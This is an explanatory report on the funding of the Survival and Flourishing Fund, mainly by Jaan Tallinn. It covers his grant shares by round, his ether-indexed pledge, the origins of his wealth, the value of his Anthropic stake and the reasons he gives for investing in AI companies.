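# Where the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from: Jaan Tallinn's wealth and investments

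## Whose money does the Survival and Flourishing Fund give away?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking programme that began in 2019 and recommends grants for a few wealthy donors to make. Most of the grants go to organisations that try to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and most of those organisations work on advanced AI. The main donor has always been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa and the internet telephone company Skype. He later invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn provided roughly 96% of the approximately $152 million in grants that SFF organised from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded nearly half of SFF's largest round so far.

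### How a donation travels

SFF holds little of the money it gives away. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because its donors, whom it calls Funders, keep their money until the grants go out. SFF's staff collect applications, organise the evaluation and publish recommendations. The evaluation uses a method called the S-process. Several recommenders each state how much good they think an applicant would do with its first dollars, its next dollars and so on. The Funder states how far to defer to each recommender, and an algorithm uses these inputs to calculate the grant amounts.

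The Funder makes the final decision on grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn could adjust the amounts in the 2025 round after the algorithm had run, and might not make some grants if they proved too difficult or time-consuming to complete.

The Funder pays grants directly or through a charitable vehicle. A common vehicle is the donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account at a community foundation or at the charitable arm of an investment firm. Stanford's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* explains that the donor gets a tax deduction for paying money in and gives up some control in exchange. The donor can then only recommend grants, which the institution that runs the account must approve. SFF has its own DAF at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, also handles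 some payments, including those of the Initiative Committee. This small group, which includes Tallinn, chooses grantees without waiting for applications.

At the other end, many projects have no charitable status and receive the money through an established charity. SFF's table, for example, lists a 2021 grant of $675,000 from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund, payable to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *July 2021*, the fund's managers, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, recorded the same $675,000 as coming "from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund".

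### Who has paid for each round

SFF's first money came indirectly from Tallinn. He had donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity co-founded by the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch, who also set up SFF. In 2019 BERI passed about $2 million on to SFF. But SFF granted about $2.9 million from its own account in 2019 and 2020, so about $0.9 million must have reached the account another way. SFF does not name a source for that money.

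Since 2020, donors have mostly paid for grants directly, and SFF's grant table lists a source for every grant. The shares below come from adding up the grants in that table. Most of the totals for grant rounds come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Round | Total | Tallinn's direct share | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $2M | none | SFF's own account |
| 2020, first half | $1.82M | 51% | SFF's own account 36%, Jed McCaleb 14% |
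| 2020, second half | $3.63M | 75% | SFF's own account 12%, McCaleb 7%, a sister organisation 6% |
| 2021, first half | $9.76M | 97.5% | McCaleb 2.5% |
| 2021, second half | $9.61M | 92% | Casey and Family Foundation 5%, McCaleb 3% |
| 2022, both rounds | $18.1M | 100% | |
| 2023, first half | $21M | 100% | |
| 2023, second half | $11.7M, plus $9.6M from Lightspeed Grants | 86% of the $11.7M | Future of Life Institute 14% |
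| 2024, main round | $19.9M | 100% | |
| 2024, AI chip round | $4.1M | 66% | Future of Life Institute 24%, Blake Borgeson 10% |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $16.6M | 100% | |
| 2025 | $34.9M | 100% | |
| 2026, main round | $63.6M | 54% | Dustin Moskovitz 46% |

The first round of 2021 is the easiest to check, because the grants in the table match the announced total to the nearest thousand dollars. Tallinn made 27 grants totaling $9,513,000. McCaleb, a programmer who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, made seven totaling $243,000, all to projects that Tallinn was also funding. McCaleb put about a quarter of a million dollars into each of four rounds and does not appear after 2021.

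The other co-funders also gave only occasionally. The Casey and Family Foundation made one grant, $500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded, joined for the second round of 2023, as Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced, and again for the 2024 round on chips with built-in ways to enforce rules about their use. Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur, added $400,000 to the chip round. Together, the named co-funders supplied about $4.4 million through 2025, or 3% of the total. Tallinn supplied about 96%, even if none of the money of unclear origin was his.

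In its call for applications for 2026, SFF named Tallinn as the Funder and estimated that the year's rounds would total $20 million to $40 million, including $14 million to $28 million for the main round. The main round came to $63.64 million. Tallinn's part is about $34.1 million (including some $9.0 million that depends on grantees raising money elsewhere) and Moskovitz's is about $29.0 million. Moskovitz's arrival explains only part of the overshoot, since Tallinn's part alone exceeded the top of the estimate.

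The split also varies widely between grantees. Lightcone is due $3,011,000 from Moskovitz and at most $671,000 from Tallinn. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is due up to $2.2 million from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz.

### How much in total

Two totals for 2019 to 2025 are in circulation, $141 million and $152 million, both based on SFF's own figures. The larger is the better measure of what SFF has organised. The $141 million is the sum of what SFF announced for each main round. It includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose grants Tallinn asked SFF to count in its 2023 announcement, and leaves out the 2024 chip round and the Initiative Committee. Removing Lightspeed and adding the other two gives $152 million, which is also the total SFF showed on its home page in early 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* keeps a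 copy of that page. Its yearly amounts do not all match the announcements (2022 is $16 million on the home page and $18 million in the announcements). The 2026 main round brings the larger total to about $216 million, counting pledges and grants still to be paid.

Most of this money goes to work on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts about $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, or 86%, under AI. Biosecurity got about $2.5 million. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

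### Matching pledges

About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations was in matching pledges, new that year, under which Tallinn pays a grantee only in proportion to what the grantee raises from other people. In a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn described them as an experiment to get applicants to fundraise more widely, because "SFF funds are getting ridiculously contested".

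The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules for matching. An applicant that opts in names a baseline sum it wants unconditionally, a matching rate, and a target for outside donations. Any recommended money up to the baseline is an ordinary grant. The next portion, up to the target multiplied by the rate, is a matching pledge, and anything beyond that is also an ordinary grant.

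The largest pledge of 2025 went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. SFF's table lists its whole recommendation, $1,607,000, as a matching pledge. The pledge matched other donations one to one through the end of December, so MIRI had to raise about $1.6 million elsewhere to collect the full amount. If it had raised $1 million, Tallinn would have owed $1 million and kept the rest. Gifts from Tallinn or any entity he funds did not count.

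Applicants have a reason to accept such terms, because the algorithm favours those who do. It first calculates what each organisation would get without matching. It then divides the value of that money plus the outside donations the pledge should attract by the value of the money alone, and multiplies the recommenders' valuations by the result. If an organisation takes its whole grant as a pledge and claims all of it, and every dollar does equal good, the multiplier is 2 at a one-to-one match and 1.25 when Tallinn gives four dollars for each outside dollar. In practice, later dollars usually do less good than earlier ones, so the real boost is smaller.

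SFF accepts donations that the giver promised before the pledge existed, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and the giver need not know about the match. Some of the outside money that the algorithm credits to a pledge would therefore have come anyway. That weakens the case for giving pledges extra weight, but it is hard to tell how much of the money this applies to.

### What it means to depend on one donor

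A conventional foundation has an endowment, a pool of invested capital set aside for its work. The Kresge Foundation in Michigan is a typical example. Its *2025 Financials* describes its main investment aim as earning returns that exceed grants, costs and inflation, so that the capital lasts. Kresge approved $177.8 million in grants in 2025. A charity that relies on Kresge can worry about changes of strategy, but the money will last beyond any one person's lifetime.

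SFF has nothing like this. Its published terms don't oblige Tallinn to fund another round, and SFF describes even an announced matching pledge as "non-binding and not a legal agreement". If Tallinn died, lost much of his wealth or lost interest, SFF would still have its software and recommenders, but before 2026 it would have had almost no money for them to allocate. Grantees would also all be affected at once, because Tallinn funds nearly every line of the 2025 table.

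So far, every SFF round with a published estimate has met or exceeded it. Tallinn's five-year public giving pledge ended with 2024. Before the 2025 round, he promised it at least $10 million, and the recommendations came to more than three times that. Grantees benefit from the extra money but can't easily budget for it. An organisation deciding whether to hire someone for three years had only a promise of $10 million for the whole field and one person's record of exceeding such promises to go on.

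SFF says the matching pledges are meant to diversify funding and make its grantees more independent. It also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for other donors of what grantees could still use beyond Tallinn's money. Moskovitz's share of the 2026 round diversifies funding far more than McCaleb's or Borgeson's ever did. But Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so a grantee that already had money from both SFF and Coefficient Giving has gained less diversity than the table suggests.

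How long Tallinn can keep giving at this rate depends on what he owns, and much of that is not cash. It includes cryptocurrency and stakes (ownership shares) in private companies. Private companies raise money by selling new shares in funding rounds, which are lettered in order (Series A, Series B and so on). The share price in the latest round is usually the best public evidence of a stake's value. Each round also causes dilution, which means an investor's percentage falls when the company issues new shares to others. For example, someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%, but owns 8% after the company sells 25 new shares to other people. The stake can still gain value if the share price has risen enough. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, after which the shares have a daily market price. Before an IPO, an owner usually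 needs both the company's permission and a willing buyer to sell, so a donor with valuable stakes can still have little cash to give.

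## How did Tallinn become rich before the AI boom?

Tallinn's first fortune came from Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. He then invested in more than a hundred start-ups and accumulated a large cryptocurrency holding, which made up most of his personal wealth by 2020. Few figures are public for what he earned at any of these steps. His giving is much better documented, because he had a public pledge from 2020 to 2024 and reported on it every year.

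### Bluemoon and Kazaa

Tallinn started out writing computer games. He founded the Estonian firm Bluemoon with two schoolmates, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu. The firm made the game SkyRoads, according to Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography. An earlier version of the game, Kosmonaut, was the first Estonian game to sell abroad and earned $5,000. Bluemoon also made music editors and internet banking software, according to Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn* (2012), a CV on the website of the University of Tartu's foundation.

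None of this made much money. By 1999 Bluemoon was close to bankruptcy, and its founders took remote programming jobs with the Swedish telecoms company Tele2 for $330 a day each. Over 250 working days that comes to about $82,500, which was an excellent wage in Estonia at the time but not enough to make them rich. The web portal they worked on, Everyday.com, failed.

Tallinn then helped write Kazaa for Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, two entrepreneurs who had also worked at Tele2. Kazaa was a peer-to-peer program, which let users' computers send files directly to one another instead of fetching them from a central server. It was very popular, but how much Tallinn earned from it is not documented.

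It isn't clear that Tallinn owned part of Kazaa. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a profile in Fortune, calls him a co-founder of Kazaa, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* calls him "founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa". But his 2012 CV lists him as a senior software developer at Kazaa in 2000 and 2001, and gives him the same title at Joltid, another peer-to-peer company, in 2002. A founder would normally own shares, while a developer might get only a salary. The CV does use "founding engineer" for his job at Skype, which suggests that he saw his position at Kazaa differently.

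### The sale of Skype

Skype, launched in 2003, used similar peer-to-peer technology for phone calls. Zennström and Friis again ran the business, and the Bluemoon programmers built much of the software. According to his CV, Tallinn was responsible for the overall architecture and major parts of the core code.

eBay paid $2.6 billion for the company in 2005, according to Fortune (2021). There is no reliable public figure for the Estonian engineers' share of that. At eBay's price, each 1% of Skype was worth $26 million before tax, so even a small stake would have made Tallinn rich.

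The engineers managed their proceeds through a company called Ambient Sound Investments. Tallinn became a partner in 2005 and reviewed the technical side of investment proposals.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* says that Tallinn made his fortune "selling Skype in 2009", but his main payout probably came in 2005, when eBay bought the company. The start of his work at Ambient Sound Investments also fits the earlier date. Semafor may have confused that sale with the one in 2009, when eBay sold most of Skype to a group of private investors. Tallinn may have received something later as well, since his CV still listed Skype as a current job in May 2012.

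### Metaplanet and the start-ups

Tallinn later set up his own investment firm, Metaplanet Holdings, which buys stakes in young companies. By April 2023, when Semafor interviewed him, he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups. A year later, the technology news site AIN (2024) reported that Metaplanet's portfolio included more than 160 companies.

Metaplanet led a €2.5 million round in December 2023 for Woola, an Estonian company that makes protective packaging out of wool. It also owns some of SpaceX and has backed Neurable, an American neurotechnology company, and WeatherXM, a Greek weather-data network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported that Metaplanet was one of three investors in a $13 million round for Fabric Systems, which makes cryptography hardware. These round sizes include other investors' money, so adding them up would badly overstate what Tallinn put in.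 The portfolio also includes DeepMind and Anthropic, which turned out to matter far more than any of the companies above.

OpenAI probably doesn't belong on the list. Kahn describes Tallinn as an early backer of the company, but in Semafor's more specific account, he offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met its staff regularly but put no money in.

One of the better-documented holdings is Faculty, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. British companies have to file accounts on a public register, and Kahn found there that Metaplanet owned just under 9% of Faculty in 2020. Tallinn had bought in with ordinary money when the company was young. Separately, he gave Faculty 350 ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000 at the time, and 50 bitcoin in March 2020, worth about $316,000. (Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain, which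 is a shared public record of transactions.)

Tallinn gave Faculty the cryptocurrency for safety research and received no shares in return. But Metaplanet already owned part of the company, so he kept an indirect interest in up to 9% of the gift. Faculty used the money to hire several AI safety specialists, whose work covered present-day problems such as bias and opaque decisions. Tallinn thought some of the same techniques, especially those that make a system's reasoning easier to follow, could also make it safer to deploy a system more intelligent than people.

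### Bitcoin and ether

Tallinn told Kahn that he gave Faculty cryptocurrency because he kept most of his personal wealth in that form. Selling some to give cash would have meant paying tax on the gain, which would have left less to give. His explanation is the clearest public statement about how he held his money.

The dates, amounts and prices of Tallinn's cryptocurrency purchases are not public. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2022, citing sources, that he had lent about $100 million to Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and had recalled most of it in 2018. If that is right, Tallinn had at least that much money he could move quickly two years before his pledge began, and he had recovered most of the loan well before Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in November 2022.

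The best-known figure for his total wealth in this period is $900 million, an estimate for 2019 by a business publication that Kahn cites without naming. It is unlikely to be precise, because outsiders could not count his coins and prices moved so fast that even a valuation based on an exact count would soon have been out of date. Ether was valued at about $1,240 in the gift to Faculty in January 2018. Tallinn's report on his giving in 2020 implies a low of about $108 that year, a fall of more than 90%. A fortune held entirely in ether could have fallen from $900 million to less than $80 million between those two points. The price never fell below $2,100 in 2024.

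### A pledge priced in ether

In 2020 Tallinn tied his giving to the unstable price of ether. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (jaan, 2020), which he posted on LessWrong under his first name, committed him to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of one ether, in US dollars.

Only "endpoint grants" counted towards the pledge. This was Tallinn's term for money that reaches the organisation that will use it. Money he gave to an intermediary did not count until the intermediary passed it on, so he could not meet the pledge by, say, moving a large sum into a charitable account and leaving it there.

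The calculation for 2022 is typical. Ether's lowest price that year was $993.64, so the minimum, 20,000 times that price, was about $19.9 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2023) reports that he made $23 million of endpoint grants, or $22.9 million after administrative costs, which exceeded the minimum by about $3 million.

A formula like this suits a donor whose wealth is mostly in ether, because the required donation falls when the donor's wealth does. Because the formula used the year's lowest price, Tallinn could have sold 20,000 ether on any day that year and raised at least the minimum, before tax.

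It was less convenient for people hoping for grants, because nobody could know the minimum until the year was over. A crash in the last week of December could still have reduced it. If the lowest price by July was $1,000, for example, the minimum would be no more than $20 million, but it could still fall.

The table compares the minimum with what Tallinn gave. He did not state the exact minimum for 2020, but *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2021) says that $4.3 million was about twice the commitment. The other figures in that row follow from this.

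| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum | Endpoint grants | Grants as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $108 | about $2.2M | $4.3M | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M | 1.2 |
| Total | | about $102M | about $144M | 1.4 |

Tallinn exceeded the minimum every year, and over the five years he gave about $42 million more than he had promised. The minimum grew almost twentyfold. It rose even in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices crashed, because ether's lowest price that year was above its lowest price in 2021.

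For a while, it looked as though the pledge might require Tallinn to give much more. In April 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2022) mentioned a large charitable project that he had left out of the 2021 total. He expected to report it later if ether held its price, because "SFF's s-process alone can't handle such amount". Ether fell below $1,000 later that year, and he ended up giving more than the minimum for 2022.

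These are Tallinn's own totals, and the categories are slightly fuzzy. The $22 million for 2021 includes $1.9 million to organisations that make grants themselves, some of which he said probably shouldn't count. Without that $1.9 million, he would still have been about 40% above the minimum. The $44 million for 2023 falls to $43.2 million when software development and administration are excluded (jaan, 2024, *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*). The $51 million for 2024 excludes $2 million of such costs.

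In SFF's grant table, Tallinn's direct share of the rounds from 2020 to 2024 adds up to about $110 million, or roughly three-quarters of the $144 million, although the two sets of figures may date some grants differently. The rest went to grantees by other routes. SFF is therefore the main channel for Tallinn's philanthropy, but its totals understate how much he gives.

He also spreads the money widely. The ten largest donations of 2023, as listed by a reader of that year's overview, add up to about $14 million, a third of the total. The largest was $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The second largest was $1.8 million to the Alignment Research Center for the team that later became METR. Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events, got $1.2 million. The Alliance to Feed the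 Earth in Disasters, which studies how to keep people fed after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, got about the same amount.

None of this shows how much ether Tallinn owned. The pledge used ether as a unit of account and didn't require him to sell any. Before tax, the five years of grants would have required at most about 155,000 ether, assuming he funded them all by selling at each year's lowest price. Selling at a higher price or using other money would have reduced that number.

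### After the pledge

In April 2025 Tallinn wrote that his philanthropy would continue, but he did not announce another formula to replace the pledge. He reported making more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter, on top of some delayed 2024 grants. His only new commitment was the $10 million minimum for SFF's 2025 round.

This guarantee was much weaker than the old one. It covered one round instead of five years, and the amount was less than a quarter of the 2024 minimum.

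A commenter asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away his fortune, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Tallinn replied that he had "no plan" because his timelines were "quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

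## What did Tallinn put into DeepMind and Anthropic, and what is it worth?

Press reports put Tallinn's total investment in Anthropic at about $60 million, and valued his stake at $18.3 billion at the end of the company's first day on the stock market, in November 2026. His earlier investment, in DeepMind, ended when Google bought that company in 2014, and cannot have earned anything close to this. Almost all of Tallinn's wealth is therefore in Anthropic shares, which he can't yet freely sell.

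### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Semafor describes Tallinn as an early financial supporter and board member, so he must have invested between 2010 and the company's sale to Google in 2014. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls him a former investor and director.

Google did not publish the price it paid for DeepMind. Press reports ranged from $400 million to about $650 million, so each 1% of the company was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million before tax. Even the highest reported price for all of DeepMind is less than 4% of the estimated value of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic.

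### Buying into Anthropic

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through MIRI, and they stayed in touch while Amodei worked at OpenAI. Accounts differ on who first raised the investment. According to Semafor, Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. According to *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), an article in the Kazakh edition of Forbes, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both could be true if Tallinn got in touch first and Amodei came back later with terms.

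Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, which raised $124 million in 2021. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and puts in one of the largest amounts. If all of the $60 million Tallinn reportedly invested in Anthropic went into that round, he supplied just under half of it. Some of the money probably went in later, because he also took part in the $580 million Series B in 2022, which Sam Bankman-Fried led.

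Tallinn had been a director of DeepMind, but he did not take a seat on Anthropic's board. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a board member who shared his worries. Tallinn was also a board observer, a role that usually lets someone attend meetings and read the papers but not vote. Forbes reported in 2026 that Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital was the only Anthropic investor with a board seat.

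### A smaller percentage of a much larger company

Anthropic has raised far more money since Tallinn invested, and each round reduced his percentage. The table shows a hypothetical 2% stake in Anthropic, held from just after its Series C in May 2023 with no shares bought or sold since. The Series C valuation comes from Forbes, and the later ones come from KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of the main investors.

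| Round | Raised | Valuation | Investor's percentage | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C | $450M | $5B | 2.00% | $100M |
| Series E | $3.5B | $61.5B | 1.89% | $1.2B |
| Series F | $13B | $183B | 1.75% | $3.2B |
| Series G | $30B | $380B | 1.61% | $6.1B |
| Series H | $65B | $965B | 1.51% | $14.5B |

The calculation treats each valuation as including the new money. In the Series F, for example, new shares worth $13 billion made up 7.1% of a company worth $183 billion, so existing shareholders kept 92.9% of their former percentage. Over the four later rounds, the investor's percentage falls by a quarter, while the stake becomes 145 times as valuable. Real investors' percentages fell further, because Anthropic also issued shares in other deals and to its staff.

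Tallinn invested before the first row of the table, when the shares were even cheaper. His reported $60 million works out to about 32 cents for each share he is now estimated to own. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, found in the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91. Sound Ventures, a firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, turned $435 million into about $7 billion, a 16-fold gain compared with about 305-fold for Tallinn.

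### The IPO and the estimates

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion by Cameron's figures. The press estimates of Tallinn's wealth, which use this closing price, are $18.3 billion in Anthropic shares and $19.7 billion in total.

At $97.17 a share, $18.3 billion is about 188 million shares, which is roughly 1.4% of the company and about four-fifths of what each of Anthropic's seven founders owns. The 305-fold gain is less certain, because the $60 million is a round number. If Tallinn put in $55 million, the gain was 333-fold, and if he put in $65 million, it was 282-fold. In each case, the investment almost tripled every year, on average, for five and a half years.

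These numbers are outsiders' estimates. American rules require a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, to list the holdings of directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Tallinn is not a director and a 1.4% stake is probably too small to count, so Anthropic would have had to list him only if he was selling shares in the IPO. Even much larger stakes can fall below the 5% threshold. No venture capital firm owns more than 5% of Anthropic, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

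The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev has made similar estimates. Its September 2026 rich list, which counted the Anthropic stake for the first time, put Tallinn first in Estonia with €10.3 billion, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции и в другие крупные* (2026) in its Russian-language edition, Деловые ведомости. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, before trading began, Äripäev raised the figure to €15.5 billion (Деловые ведомости, *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, 2026).

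That is about $17.9 billion at the exchange rate Äripäev was using that autumn. The other estimate, recalculated at the $83 offer price, comes to about $17.0 billion. A 5% gap is small for a fortune of this kind and suggests that both estimates are based on roughly the right number of shares. The agreement is weaker evidence if both took that number from the same source.

The rich list also forecast that Tallinn could have €25 billion to €30 billion in 2027, enough to put him among the hundred richest people in the world. This now looks optimistic. The forecast assumed a market value for Anthropic of nearly $2 trillion, and even the bottom of the range would need a share price of roughly $145. Raivo Sormunen, one of the list's compilers, said the forecast depended entirely on Anthropic's share price in a year's time.

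### One company, 93% of the fortune

According to the press figures, Tallinn's Anthropic stake makes up about 93% of his wealth ($18.3 billion of $19.7 billion). His other assets are worth about $1.4 billion, more than his total estimated wealth in 2019 ($900 million). They include his remaining cryptocurrency, his share of SpaceX and his stakes in well over a hundred start-ups, among them the AI companies Zyphra and Rain AI.

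The table shows how much the value of 188 million shares changed over the first two days of trading. The last price comes from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| | Share price | Value of Tallinn's estimated stake |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $15.6B |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $21.0B |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $18.3B |
| Second close, 20 November | $88.30 | $16.6B |

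The $19.7 billion estimate was out of date within a day. If nothing else he owned changed in value, Tallinn was worth about $18.0 billion by the second close.

A 10% fall from the first close would cut the value of Tallinn's Anthropic stake by about $1.8 billion. That is about fifty times the $34.9 million of SFF's 2025 round, and more than everything he owns outside Anthropic. The shares fell 9% on the second day, which cut the stake's value by about $1.7 billion.

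If Anthropic's shares became worthless, Tallinn's remaining $1.4 billion would still cover forty SFF grant rounds the size of 2025's, provided that he could turn it into cash and still wanted to give. But much of that money is in young technology companies, and a crash bad enough to ruin Anthropic would probably damage many of them too. Dustin Moskovitz, SFF's other main donor, also invested in Anthropic's Series A, so he shares some of this risk.

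### From shares to grants

Investors who owned shares before an IPO usually have to accept a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Without one, many of them could sell at once and push down the price. Anthropic's lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares it has yet to issue, such as those from employees' stock options.

Anthropic is releasing these shares in stages. According to MarketWatch's reading of the prospectus, up to 315 million became available on the first day, but these belonged to current and former staff and to directors and officers other than the founders. Up to 303 million more will be released on 15 December 2026, another 303 million on 5 January 2027, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. A further 1.7 billion will follow shortly after the company reports its 2026 results. More will follow after each later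 earnings report, until all the shares can be sold about a year after the IPO.

How much of this Tallinn can sell, and when, depends on the terms of his own agreement. If the four winter releases were spread evenly over all the locked-up shares, he could sell about 16 million shares by early February, for about $1.4 billion before tax at the second day's closing price.

He might not want to sell quickly even when he can. His estimated stake equals about a sixth of all the shares sold in the IPO, and more than a fifth of the 857 million traded on the first day. Selling it all within a few days would probably lower the price he got. Other investors will be selling at the same time, and MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer expects the extra supply to hold down the price for much of the next year.

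Tax would take another part. Tallinn paid so little for the shares that more than 99% of their value is gain. At an illustrative tax rate of 20%, selling $100 million of them would leave about $80 million to give away. The actual tax depends partly on whether Tallinn owns the shares personally or through a company. An Estonian company generally pays income tax on its profits only when it distributes them, so it could sell shares and reinvest the proceeds without owing tax immediately, but might owe tax once the money left the company.

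Giving away the shares themselves can avoid some of this, as with the cryptocurrency Tallinn gave to Faculty. A donor-advised fund can often accept shares and then sell them. Lock-up agreements often allow such gifts, but the recipient normally has to wait as long as the donor would have before selling.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that began the IPO process, says that existing stockholders would sell shares in the offering itself, alongside the company. Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, or roughly 1.4% of their stake, for about $280 million. Selling the same fraction of Tallinn's estimated stake would have raised about $218 million before tax. That is slightly more than all the grants and pledges SFF has organised so far, so even a very small sale would greatly increase the cash Tallinn could give.

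Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy, although the pledge isn't legally binding. It doesn't cover Tallinn, whose own pledge has expired. Press estimates don't show how much of Tallinn's stake is still available for grants, because outsiders could easily miss a private sale, a gift to a charitable account or a loan secured on the shares.

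## Why invest in companies one fears, and do the reasons hold up?

Tallinn says he invests in AI companies to gain a voice in them and to take the place of investors who don't care about safety. He also says he tries not to speed the companies up. It is plausible that he displaced such investors in Anthropic's first funding round, but this is hard to prove, and the more his money simply replaced theirs, the less the investment achieved. There is little evidence that he has influenced the companies, and he now claims very little influence. By December 2026 he was calling for a halt to the training of new AI models, which would include Anthropic's.

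### The case for investing

Tallinn defended the strategy in May 2024 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. The strongest case for it assumes that the company will be built, and its shares bought, whatever one worried investor does. If all the owners care only about returns, everyone with access to the managers will push for growth. An owner who fears the technology can ask about safety and suggest directors. And if that owner's money replaces someone else's, the company has no more to spend than it would have had otherwise.

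A cautious company at the front of the field might also influence its rivals. When Hsu interviewed Tallinn again in April 2026, Anthropic had recently held back a powerful model called Mythos, setting an example that a company far behind the leaders could not have set. Tallinn called the decision the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not restrain themselves, and he hoped it would ease the pressure on other companies.

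Profits are another possible reason to invest, though Tallinn did not give them as a reason in either interview. He told Hsu that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. His Anthropic stake, at about $18 billion, could in principle pay for 18 years of safety work at that rate. The profits help justify the investment only if they go to such work and the work does more good than the investment did harm.

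### Doubts from the start

Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic even in 2021. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he later told Semafor that he had also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race.

By April 2023 Tallinn was more pessimistic. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced experiments for six months, and Anthropic had not signed. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting on it in public. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than the other labs, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train a model.

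A year later he told Hsu that he still invested in AI companies when he thought it would make things safer, although a full-time team now handled most of his investing. The two interviews are compatible if "Plan A" meant steering the industry from inside. Someone can give up on that and still prefer owning the shares to leaving them to others, but this is a much more modest reason to invest. It also requires asking, for every deal, who else would have bought the shares, which an investment team doesn't normally need to know.

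### Whose money did Tallinn replace?

Suppose Tallinn puts $50 million into a company that could have raised $40 million of that from other people. He has displaced $40 million of other investors' money and added $10 million to the company's funding. Every dollar he invests does one or the other. If others would have supplied the full $50 million, his investment only changes who owns the shares and doesn't accelerate the company. If they would have supplied none of it, he has displaced nobody and has helped to create a competitor in a race he wants to slow down.

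Displacement also makes influence less likely, because a company that could easily replace an investor has little reason to make concessions to them. Tallinn would have had the most bargaining power if Anthropic had badly needed his money, but then his money would also have accelerated the company most.

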